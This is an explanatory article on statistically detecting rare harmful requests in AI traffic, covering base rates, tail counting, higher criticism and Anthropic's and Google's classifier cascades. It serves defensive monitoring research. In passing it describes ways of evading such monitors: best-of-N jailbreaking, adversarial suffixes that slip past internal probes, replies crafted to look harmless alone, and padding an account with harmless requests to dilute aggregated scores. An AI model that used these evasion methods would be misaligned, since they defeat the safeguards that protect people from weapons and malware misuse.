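# Detecting rare harmful requests in AI traffic by monitoring the tail of the distribution

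## Why rare harmful requests are hard to see in AI traffic

Companies that offer AI models online monitor the requests people send because a few of those people want help with serious harm, such as writing malware or building a weapon. Some ask directly, while others use a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model give help it would otherwise refuse. Large services receive millions of requests a day, and very few are harmful. The true share of harmful requests in the traffic is called the prevalence, or base rate.

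OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, and about 0.07% of the users active in a given week, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures concern people in distress, not misuse, but they illustrate the scale. OpenAI added that such conversations are difficult to detect and measure because they are so rare. The two figures differ sevenfold because prevalence depends on what is counted, in this case messages or users. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which deals with posts on a content platform, weights each post by how often people saw it, so a violating post that nobody saw adds nothing to the measured prevalence.

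Averages are nearly useless for detecting rare harmful requests in large volumes of traffic. Suppose a classifier scores every request from 0 to 1, and one day the scores of 100 requests out of 10 million rise from 0 to 1. The average score rises by only 0.00001. Tail monitoring is meant to catch such changes by watching only the tail, the small share of traffic at the extreme end of some measure.

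### The path of a request

Take a user who asks Claude, Anthropic's model, for a program that steals passwords. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of classifiers, themselves specially trained or prompted Claude models, that run alongside the conversation, each looking for one kind of violation. A classifier of this general type typically produces a harm score, a number that is higher the more likely the request is to be harmful. (Some providers save money with a cascade, in which a cheap detector reads all traffic and passes its suspicious cases to a more expensive one.)

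A classifier's score has no effect until someone chooses a threshold and decides what happens above it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) treats the score and the threshold separately, because a detector may rank hostile prompts above harmless ones quite well and still be unfit for use if every workable threshold blocks too many legitimate prompts. When one of Anthropic's classifiers fires, the company can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether.

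If a request triggers no real-time classifier, the model replies and the provider logs the request, so it can look at it again later. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 2026, requires 30 days of storage for business customers who previously had none and want to use the company's most capable models. Anthropic keeps chats that its systems flag as violations for up to two years, and their scores for up to seven. However, Anthropic's *Covered Models* for a limited time lets eligible companies use some of these models without retention in their own internal applications. The real-time classifiers still run on that traffic, but the provider has no stored history to search later.

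Microsoft says that, in its Azure OpenAI service, algorithms combine the classifier results across a customer's requests and score the pattern for potential abuse, giving more weight to frequent or severe hits and to repeated jailbreak attempts. A language model may then review a sample of the flagged material. If that review does not reach the required confidence, an authorised employee may read the material. Microsoft emails customers it finds to be abusing the service and usually gives them a chance to explain, but they can lose access if the abuse is serious or repeated. In the most serious cases, a provider may also go to law enforcement, as OpenAI does when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

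The password thief's request can therefore be examined twice, first on its own within moments, and again days later alongside whatever else the same person sent.

### Three meanings of "tail"

"The tail" usually means the highest harm scores. Engineers locate it with a quantile, the value below which a given share of observations falls. For example, 10,000 out of 10 million requests score above the 0.999 quantile, also called the 99.9th percentile. An observation above a chosen threshold is called an exceedance. When a threshold is so high that past data contain few or no exceedances, statisticians use extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, to extrapolate beyond the observed data.

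A prompt can also be extreme because it is unlike the rest of the traffic, whatever its harm score. Computer security has long used this idea under the name anomaly detection, which *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes as treating everything unusual as suspect. Nobody has to describe the attack in advance, but Axelsson also noted that an attacker can gradually train the system to treat his behaviour as normal. For text, a common measure of unusualness is perplexity, which is high when a passage is improbable under a language model.

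The third meaning concerns rare groups of related activity, such as one account, a cluster of near-identical prompts, or a campaign run from many places. Each request in the group may look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. OpenAI describes the same difficulty within a conversation, where signs of risk can be spread over many messages or buried among ordinary ones. Finding such groups requires counting across the whole stream, and keeping exact counts for every possible group takes a great deal of memory. A sketch, which is a small data structure that summarises a stream in one pass, avoids this by giving approximate answers with a bounded error.

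A harmful request can appear in any one of these tails without appearing in the others. A fluent, polite request for a weapon recipe may get a high harm score even though its phrasing is ordinary and its sender is unknown. Fifty ordinary chemistry questions from one account may be alarming only when read together. Many unusual requests are also harmless, such as one for a poem in a rare dialect.

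Experiments provide evidence of a gap between harm scores and unusualness. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, and a simple perplexity filter, on twelve families of jailbreaks. Each detector's threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. One family, SAA, attaches an adversarial suffix to the request, a string that makes the text highly improbable. On Llama-2, a small open chat model, the perplexity filter caught every SAA prompt and the four internal detectors caught none. But over all twelve families, the best internal detector caught 36% on average and the perplexity filter 17%, since many jailbreaks read like normal prose. The filter's perfect score on SAA comes from 500 prompts that all carry the same underlying request, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

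### Recall, precision and the base rate

Three quantities describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. Recall and the false positive rate depend on the detector and the kind of inputs it receives. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are harmful, and people misjudge precision when they overlook this.

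Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, so that prevalence is 1 in 100,000. Its detector has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which sounds excellent. It finds 90 of the 100. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 10,000 false alarms. Precision is 90 out of roughly 10,090, or about 0.9%. In general, with prevalence π, recall r and false positive rate f,

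precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Perfect recall would lift precision in the example only to 1.0%. Cutting the false positive rate does far more:

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 47% |

Axelsson made this argument about break-ins to computer networks. He imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each appearing in ten records. Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With 70% recall, the share of real alarms would fall only to 58%. He concluded that the false alarm rate is the main limit on such systems. He also cited studies of power station and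 mill operators suggesting that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

False alarms also take labour to review. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, used a rate of 12 alerts per analyst per hour to calculate that a typical detector reading network packets at 2011 volumes would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. At the same rate, the 10,090 daily flags in the example would occupy about 105 people working eight hours each. That number is only a rough guide, because reading a chat is different from checking a network alert and automated review can do much of the work. The volume of harmless traffic is also why Erbacher objects to accuracy as a measure, since a detector gets credit for all the harmless traffic it doesn't flag. In the example, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.999%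 accurate, compared with 99.9% for the example detector.

The flags are still useful despite their low precision. About 1 in 112 flagged requests is harmful, compared with 1 in 100,000 in the traffic as a whole, so harmful requests are almost 900 times more common among flagged requests. That precision is high enough for a second automated check to work with, but too low to justify closing someone's account over a single flag.

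A detector's false positive rate on real traffic can also be higher than the rate the provider chose. The standard method is to score a set of harmless prompts and set the threshold at a high quantile of those scores; the 0.95 quantile should give 5% false positives. Tehabsim and colleagues did this with 200 purpose-written instructions, then applied the threshold to prompts from real users. For one detector, the false positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it was protecting. The cause was the kind of prompt used for calibration, since equally small samples of real-user prompts gave lower rates. Distribution shift, a change over time in the traffic a detector receives, can make a threshold inaccurate in the same way, even if the provider first calibrated it on real traffic.

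Their results also suggest that the 90% recall in the example is probably optimistic. Even at a 1% false positive rate, ten times the 0.1% assumed above, none of the internal detectors averaged more than 42% recall across the twelve families.

### Flagging, noticing and estimating

Everything so far concerns the decision to block a single request, pass it on, or let it through. To make that decision, a provider needs assurances about the detector's recall and false positive rate, both on current traffic and against people trying to evade it. Assurances about evasion are much harder to get. Tehabsim and colleagues tested published jailbreaks whose senders did not try to evade detection, so a determined attacker would probably get past the detector more often than those jailbreaks did.

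Noticing that traffic has changed is a different task, and in some ways an easier one, because evidence can build up over many requests. The example detector raises about 10,090 flags on a normal day. If requests arrive independently, that count typically varies by about 100, its square root. Suppose a new jailbreak spreads and harmful requests rise from 100 to 600. The detector raises 450 more flags, over four times the usual variation, so the provider can tell that something has happened even though about 95% of the flags are still false. The provider needs to limit how often the alarm sounds when nothing has changed, and to know roughly how large a change it will catch and how soon. In real traffic, a product launch or the start of the school term also moves the count, and the provider cannot distinguish these from an attack using the count alone.

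To estimate how often harm occurs, the provider needs a range that contains the true prevalence with a stated confidence, but it does not have to catch anyone. Flag counts are unreliable for this purpose because a small error in the assumed false positive rate can greatly distort the estimate. If the provider believes the rate is 0.10% but it is really 0.11%, there will be 1,000 unexplained flags a day, and the usual correction would turn the 100 harmful requests into an estimate of about 1,200. The same error would hardly matter for blocking. It is safer to estimate prevalence by drawing requests at random, with known probabilities, and labeling them carefully.

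### Random samples and the rule of three

Random samples often miss rare events. A 1% sample of the example traffic holds 100,000 requests and, on average, one of the 100 harmful ones. On about 37% of days it holds none. It misses every request in a campaign of ten about 90% of the time. Reviewers also can't read 100,000 requests a day carefully, and if they read 1,000 at random, they have about a 1% chance of seeing even one harmful request. Because of such failures, Herman, a data scientist at the monitoring company WhyLabs, argues for using sketches of all the data instead of samples, though WhyLabs builds a sketching tool.

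Finding no harmful requests in a sample still gives some information about how common they are. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, wrote for surgeons who reported operations without a single complication. They recommended a formula now widely known as the rule of three: if an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, provided n is greater than 30. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent checks all find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3. At any higher rate, all n checks would find nothing less than 5% of the time.

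In the example service, if reviewers check 1,000 requests and find none harmful, the upper limit on harmful requests is 0.3% of traffic, or 30,000 a day, while the true number is 100. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 checks with no harmful requests found, which is 25,000 hours of work at 12 checks an hour. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the reviewers would have only a 5% chance of checking that many requests without finding a harmful one. Weighted sampling, which draws high-scoring requests more often and corrects for this in the estimate, can reduce the work.

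The rule also assumes that requests are chosen for review at random and that reviewers recognise the harmful ones. If reviewers miss half of the harmful requests they check, the limit doubles to about 6/n. They are most likely to miss jailbreaks that disguise their purpose.

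## When counting extreme scores detects what the average misses

A provider can also look for rare harm without reading any requests, by checking whether the day's harm scores include more high values than harmless traffic would produce. Statisticians call this detecting a sparse mixture, where most scores come from one distribution and a small unknown fraction may come from a second, higher one. In 1997, Yuri Ingster worked out how common and how high the second group must be before any test can detect it. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, then described a simple test that requires no knowledge of either quantity and, at least in very large samples, does as well as the best possible test.

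The idealised problem has n independent scores, one per request. Harmless requests have scores that follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Either all n requests are harmless, or a fraction n^(−β) of them are harmful and have scores from the same curve shifted upward by √(2r log n), where log is the natural logarithm. Harmful requests are rarer when β is larger and score higher when r is larger. With a million requests, β = 1/2 means 1,000 are harmful, β = 3/4 means about 32, and β = 1 means one. Setting r = 1 gives a shift of 5.26, slightly above the highest score that a million harmless requests typically produce.

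Real harm scores do not follow a bell curve, but a provider can use their ranks to convert them to one. A request that scores higher than 99.9% of harmless traffic gets a converted score of 3.09, because 99.9% of the bell curve lies below 3.09. On this scale, a good detector has a shift of 4, which gives 82% recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A shift of 2 gives 14% recall at that rate and 37% at a rate of 1%. The 37% figure is close to the 36% average across jailbreak families for the best internal detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested.

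### A hundred harmful requests in a million

Suppose a provider scores 1,000,000 requests in a day and 100 of them are harmful, with scores shifted up by 4. The average score rises by 0.0004. The average score from a million harmless requests varies by chance with a standard error of 0.001, so the harmful requests move it by 0.4 standard errors, too little to notice.

Now count the scores above 4 instead. Harmless traffic puts about 32 there, give or take 5.6. Half of the harmful requests also land there, so the count rises to about 82, nearly 9 standard deviations above normal. The result depends heavily on the level at which the provider counts:

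| Level | Harmless scores above it | Extra scores, shift of 4 | Rise in standard deviations | Extra scores, shift of 2 | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,750 | 95 | 0.6 | 48 | 0.3 |
| 3.09 (99.9th percentile) | 1,000 | 82 | 2.6 | 14 | 0.4 |
| 3.5 | 233 | 69 | 4.5 | 7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 32 | 50 | 8.9 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 4.5 | 3.4 | 31 | 16.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

At the 99.9th percentile, the provider counts most of the harmful requests, but also so many harmless ones that the count rises by only 2.6 standard deviations. Chance alone produces a rise that large on about one day in 200. Raising the level to 4.5 excludes two-thirds of the harmful requests and nearly all of the harmless ones. The 16.7 in the last row overstates the strength of the evidence a little, because such a small count no longer follows a bell curve, but 34 scores where 3 or 4 are normal is still decisive.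 With a shift of 2, no level helps.

The provider has to set the level from earlier traffic. If it recomputed the 99.9th percentile every day, 1,000 of the day's million scores would lie above it, however many requests were harmful.

Harmful requests move the average by n^(−β) times their shift, while its standard error is n^(−1/2). When β is above 1/2, meaning there are fewer than about √n harmful requests, this movement shrinks towards zero relative to the standard error as n grows, so the average fails to detect them. Donoho and Jin proved that Fisher's method, a classical test that adds up the logarithms of the individual significance levels, fails in the same range. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) notes that tests based on the average or the variance can work well when β is below 1/2.

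The average is better for detecting a small shift in every score. If every score rose by 0.01, the average would rise by 10 standard errors, while the count above 4 would rise by about one request. A provider that wants to detect both kinds of change needs both measures.

### The detection boundary

Ingster's result is a curve that separates the cases a test can detect from those that no test can:

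ρ(β) = β − 1/2, for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4

ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for 3/4 < β < 1.

If r is above ρ(β), the best test's false-alarm and miss probabilities both go to zero as n grows. If r is below ρ(β), the two probabilities add up to nearly 1 for every test, about the same as guessing.

Both branches follow from counting scores above a level, as in the table. Write the level as √(2q log n), so that a larger q means a higher level. Ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of n, about n^(1−q) harmless scores exceed it, and their count varies by the square root of that number. If the level is above the shift, about n^(1−β−(√q−√r)²) harmful scores exceed it. Dividing the harmful count by the variation in the harmless count gives n raised to the power

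(1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)².

If some choice of q makes this exponent positive, the harmful scores eventually become detectable. The exponent is largest when √q = 2√r, which corresponds to a level of twice the shift. Although harmful scores are most common around the shift itself, they are easier to detect at this higher level because harmless scores thin out faster than harmful ones. The exponent there equals r − (β − 1/2), which is positive when r is above the first branch.

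The second branch applies when r is above 1/4. Twice the shift is then higher than √(2 log n). Almost no harmless scores reach √(2 log n), so counting above a higher level only loses harmful ones. The best level is therefore near √(2 log n), where the exponent is 1 − β − (1 − √r)². The exponent is positive when r exceeds (1 − √(1 − β))². In this range, detection depends on whether any harmful request scores higher than all the harmless ones.

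A provider could check that by watching only the day's highest score. Donoho and Jin showed that this alarm is as good as any test, in the limit, when β is 3/4 or more, which means about 32 or fewer harmful requests in a million. With more harmful requests, the alarm needs a larger shift than the best test does. The difference is small for 100 harmful requests in a million (a shift of 2.22 instead of 2.15) and grows as they become more common.

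In the worked example, β is 2/3, so the boundary lies at r = 1/6, or a shift of about 2.15. A shift of 4 is far above it and a shift of 2 is just below. But the boundary is exact only for unlimited data, and a million scores are not enough to detect shifts close to it. With a shift of 2.3, the best level in the example gives a rise of only 0.8 standard deviations. Donoho and Jin calculated a case with β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, where detection is possible in theory. The expected rise at the best level was 1.6 standard deviations for a million scores and 2.3 for ten billion. Their test statistic typically exceeds both values by chance.

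### Scanning every level at once

The best level depends on how common and how high the harmful scores are, and the provider knows neither. Higher criticism solves this by trying every level. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young researcher proud of finding 11 significant results among 250 tests at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results was itself significant, and Donoho and Jin extended this from the 5% level to all levels.

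The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert each score to a p-value, the share of harmless traffic that scores at least as high. A score of 4 becomes about 0.00003.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and call the i-th one p₍ᵢ₎.
3. At each p₍ᵢ₎, compare the share of requests with p-values that small, i/n, with the share that harmless traffic would produce, which is p₍ᵢ₎ itself. Divide the difference by its standard deviation:

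   HCᵢ = √n (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).

4. Take the largest HCᵢ, usually over the smaller half of the p-values, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a critical value.

Each HCᵢ is the same kind of quantity as the table's "rise in standard deviations". The largest of many such values is more likely to be high by chance, so the critical value must be higher than for a single level. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, found the critical value by simulating harmless data 100,000 times. For a 1% chance of a false alarm, it was about 4.0 with 125,000 scores and barely changed with the number of scores. A test at one level chosen in advance would need 2.33. A 1% test run daily gives three or four false alarms a year.

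The critical value of 4.0 is for a modified version that ignores p-values below 1/n. Without this change, the smallest p-value often produces a huge HCᵢ by chance, and the critical value rises to about 10. For a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the critical values are 5.0 with the change and 31 without it.

In the worked example, a shift of 4 raises the statistic far above these values, while a shift of 2 adds less than half a standard deviation at any level. A shift of 2 is enough if harmful requests are more common. In their review, Donoho and Jin simulated a million scores with 1,000 of them shifted by 2, and the statistics were well separated from those of purely harmless data.

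### Detecting without identifying

An alarm of this kind means that the traffic contains harmful requests, but it may not help much in finding them. In that simulation, about 300 scores would exceed 3.5, compared with 233 from harmless traffic alone. A provider that reviewed all 300 would find about 67 harmful requests and miss the other 933. Lowering the threshold would catch more harmful requests but also flag many more harmless ones.

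Donoho and Jin treat identifying the harmful requests as a separate and harder task than detecting their presence. In the limit, it requires r > β, or a shift of more than √(2 log(1/π)), where π is the prevalence. Harmless requests that score above that height are rarer than harmful requests, so a threshold there can catch most of the harmful ones with few false alarms. For a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the shift has to exceed 4.29, twice the 2.15 required for detection in a million requests. The shift of 4 in the worked example is too small. About 50 of the 82 requests that score above 4 are harmful, and another 50 harmful requests score below it.

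More traffic makes it easier to detect that harmful requests are present, but not to identify which requests they are. If prevalence stays at 1 in 10,000 and traffic grows from one million to ten million requests, the boundary for detection falls from 2.15 to about 1.5, while the boundary for identification stays at 4.29. A large service may therefore have solid evidence of harmful requests in its traffic but be unable to tell which users are responsible.

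### What the test takes for granted

The calculations above assume that the provider knows the exact distribution of harmless scores. Small errors in that distribution have a large effect on the expected count in the tail. If harmless scores spread just 5% more widely than the provider believes, the count above 4 rises from 32 to about 70, an increase of 6.7 standard deviations, even with no harmful requests.

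Donoho and Jin's review gives a real example of this sensitivity. They compared the activity of 3,571 genes in two types of leukaemia and got a higher criticism score of 6.1. If unaffected genes follow a bell curve, the probability of getting such a score by chance is about 0.00005. When they instead estimated the probability by shuffling the data to remove any real differences, it was about 0.01, or 200 times higher. They still concluded that the differences were real, but a provider that set its alarm threshold using the bell curve would get far more false alarms than it expected.

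A large service also has no day free of harmful requests to use as a reference, so it can only compare today's scores with those of an ordinary period. The test therefore detects an increase in harmful requests above the usual amount. The reference scores vary randomly too, so if they come from one earlier day with the same number of requests, the 8.9 standard deviations in the example fall to about 6.3.

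Another assumption is that scores are independent, which is doubtful when requests come from shared templates or automated scripts. If every harmless request arrived in ten identical copies, the count above 4 would vary about three times as much, and the rise of 8.9 standard deviations would shrink to 2.8. The review cites work by Peter Hall and Jiashun Jin showing that higher criticism can perform poorly when scores are strongly correlated. They developed a version that exploits the correlations, but the provider must know them or estimate them accurately.

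Correlation among harmful requests can make them easier to detect if the provider groups requests first. *The Impossibility Region for Detecting Sparse Mixtures using the Higher Criticism* (Donoho and Kipnis, 2021) covers signals that come in groups, where either every score in a group is shifted or none is. Summing the k scores in each group and dividing by √k multiplies the shift by √k.

Suppose a million accounts send four requests each, and 100 of those accounts send only harmful requests with a shift of 2. Among the four million separate scores, the count above any level rises by less than one standard deviation. Combining each account's four scores raises the shift to 4, which is the easy case in the table. An abuser can undo this by adding 12 harmless requests to the four harmful ones, which brings the account's combined shift back to 2.

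Counting extreme scores also requires some harmful requests, though not all, to score higher than harmless ones. It would probably not reveal the SAA jailbreaks, for example, if the scores came from the internal detectors that missed them. Cai and Wu let the signal strength vary and found that, in the limit, the strongest signals determine whether detection is possible. If only 30 of the 100 harmful requests in the example had a shift of 4 and the rest looked harmless, about 13 scores would exceed 4.5, five standard deviations above the 3 or 4 expected from harmless traffic alone.

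### Other shapes of score

Harmful scores need not be a shifted copy of harmless ones. Cai and Wu derived a boundary for a much wider class of distributions. For each s, take the level that a share n^(−s) of harmless scores exceeds, and suppose that a score at that level is n^γ(s) times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one. (In their theorem, the lower tail counts as well.) Under some technical conditions, detection is possible when β is below

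β* = 1/2 + max [γ(s) − s + min(s, 1)/2],

where the maximum is over all s ≥ 0 and counts as zero if it is negative. The reasoning is the same as before. The term γ(s) − s measures how many harmful scores reach the level, and min(s, 1)/2 accounts for the random variation in harmless ones. That variation stops mattering once s exceeds 1, because fewer than one harmless score is then likely to be so high.

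They also proved that higher criticism reaches this boundary when harmless scores follow a bell curve, for any distribution of harmful scores that meets those conditions. Kotekal (2021) reports in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* that Marc Ditzhaus later extended this result to many other distributions of harmless scores. Kotekal also warns that reducing rich data to one number per item can lose information that matters for detection. A harm score reduces a prompt to one number, so even the best possible test on the scores may perform far worse than the best test on the full text.

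Higher criticism is not always the best test, even for single scores. Arias-Castro and Ying (2018), in *Detection of Sparse Mixtures*, studied harmless scores with a power-law tail, where the share above a high level t falls only as fast as t^(−a). Very high harmless scores are then fairly common, so shifted scores do not stand out above them. But the shifted scores cluster around the size of the shift, and a provider can find this cluster by counting scores within short intervals instead of above a level.

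Arias-Castro and Ying write the shift in this setting as n^(r/(a+1)). Counting scores within intervals works when r > 2β − 1, while every test that counts scores above a level, including higher criticism, requires r > (1 + 1/a)(2β − 1). With a million scores, 100 of them harmful, and a = 1, the shift must exceed roughly 10 for interval counts to detect it and roughly 100 for counts above a level.

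In theory, checking intervals of scores works better than the ordinary tests when the sample is large enough. Simulations with 30,000 scores showed this advantage when the tails were heavy, but with lighter tails the ordinary tests did better. Checking all intervals also takes time proportional to the square of the number of scores, which would be impractical for millions of requests without shortcuts.

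Converting scores by rank does not remove this problem, because the scores stay clustered on the new scale. Something similar could happen in AI traffic if an attacker sent many near-identical prompts, which would all get nearly the same score. A provider would then do better to look for an unusual number of requests near that score than above it.

### Uses so far

Most of the applications Donoho and Jin reviewed come from genetics and astronomy. Researchers used higher criticism to look for many weak genetic influences on rheumatoid arthritis, and to confirm an unexplained cold spot in the radiation left over from the early universe. In a search for gravitational waves, a modified version of the method made one type of source 30% more detectable.

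Disease surveillance is closer to the provider's problem. Daniel Neill and his colleague Lingwall compared each region's current case count with T earlier counts from the same region. If d of the earlier counts were larger, they set the p-value to (d + 1)/(T + 1). This works without assuming that the counts follow a bell curve, and a provider could treat harm scores the same way. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(T + 1), so p-values of one in a million require either about a million reference scores or extrapolation using extreme value theory.

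The review appeared in 2015, before companies offered large language models to the public, and the later papers discussed here are theoretical. None of them tests higher criticism on requests to a language model, so they don't show how well it would work there or whether any provider already uses it. A provider that stores its harm scores could try it on past traffic with little computation, since the main step is sorting the scores.

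## Anthropic's and Google's classifiers for production traffic

The tests in the previous section take a detector's scores as input. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google each published a detailed account of such a detector for live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic guards Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google detects requests for help with cyberattacks. Both systems are cascades with a language model as the second stage.

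*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which used a language model to generate training examples from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. One classifier read the user's prompt and a second read only the model's reply. With both classifiers, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers also raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%.

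The 2025 work is better known for its red-teaming, in which outsiders tried to break the system for money. In more than 3,000 hours, none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a forbidden set. But they attacked an earlier prototype that refused far more harmless requests than the version with the 0.38-point increase. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak.

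### Scoring the whole exchange

The second classifier of 2025 scored the reply without the prompt. Attackers exploited this by eliciting replies that looked harmless alone but were plainly harmful when read with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then the prompt and the growing reply together, a few tokens (word fragments) at a time, so it can stop a reply partway through.

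This design uses about 50% more compute than the 2025 design because a larger model now reads the reply. It also seems harder to evade. Red-teamers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, roughly half the rate for the 2025 design (13 in 695,000).

### Two stages and a probe

To cut the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier, which costs about a third as much to run, in front of the larger one. It screens all traffic and passes on about 10%. Its flags only send exchanges to the larger classifier, so it can flag many harmless ones without annoying users. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so making it cheaper saves the most money.

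The cheapest first stage reuses work that Claude has already done. While producing each token, a language model computes many thousands of internal numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p = σ(w·a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a mid-sized open model, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier takes about 8 billion, or 20,000 times as many.

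Such a probe is hard to train because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score after every token. If two conversations begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for their shared, harmless beginning towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the training error at each token in proportion to exp(z), where z is the average of the probe's raw score (the sum before σ) over the last 16 tokens. A low score on the harmless beginning then adds little to the error, even if the conversation later turns harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a heavy penalty. The averaging also stops a single odd token from triggering an alarm.

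They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the Haiku classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two raw scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. A very high score from one can therefore get an exchange flagged even if the other's score is doubtful.

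| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Newer models and better engineering account for some of this reduction, since an updated second-stage classifier alone cut compute threefold.

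### What the alarm threshold guarantees

Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds using WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They chose the threshold at which the exchange classifier would refuse 0.1% of those conversations.

This method's guarantee does not depend on how the scores are distributed. If the threshold is the k-th highest score among n calibration conversations, a new conversation from the same source has a k/(n + 1) chance of exceeding it, because its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 possible ranks. The calibration set still has to be large. With 10,000 conversations, only 10 lie above a 0.1% threshold, and the true alarm rate typically differs from the 0.1% target by about a third of the target. With a million conversations, it typically differs by about 3% of the target.

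The guarantee covers only traffic like the calibration data. On Anthropic's own traffic, the exchange classifier refused 0.038%, well under half the rate set on WildChat. That error favoured the provider, but Tehabsim and colleagues' detector raised more alarms than its set rate when they moved it to prompts from real users. The guarantee also does not limit missed attacks, because the calculation involves no harmful requests, so a detector that scored every request at random would have the same guaranteed alarm rate.

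Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without acting on it, and measured a refusal rate of 0.05% over December 2025. They contrast this with 0.38% for the 2025 system. However, their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the exchange classifier, the cascade and the probe do not account for most of the drop. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones but uses much less compute.

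A refusal rate also differs slightly from a false positive rate, because some refusals are correct. In the example service, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals a day, of which at most 100, or 2%, can be correct. The paper doesn't report precision on production traffic, so nobody outside Anthropic knows the real figure. Precision of 2% or less may be acceptable when the only consequence is that 1 request in 2,000 is refused.

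The choice of threshold is also a policy decision. For Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model with stronger cyber abilities, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin of its cyber classifiers. The classifiers let a request through only if it looks very clearly safe, so they block many harmless security tasks. Anthropic accepts these extra false positives because it expects to miss fewer dangerous requests.

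### Seventeen hundred hours of attack

Recall against determined attackers can't be calculated, so Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack the system. Participants received eight forbidden questions about weapons and tried to find one method that would get detailed answers to all of them, for rewards of up to $35,000. A language model graded each answer against a checklist made from an unguarded model's answers. An answer was successful if it earned at least half as many points as the unguarded model's answer. A method that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability, listed in the table above as a "serious weakness".

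Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours red-teaming the final system, making about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, but no method that worked on all eight questions.

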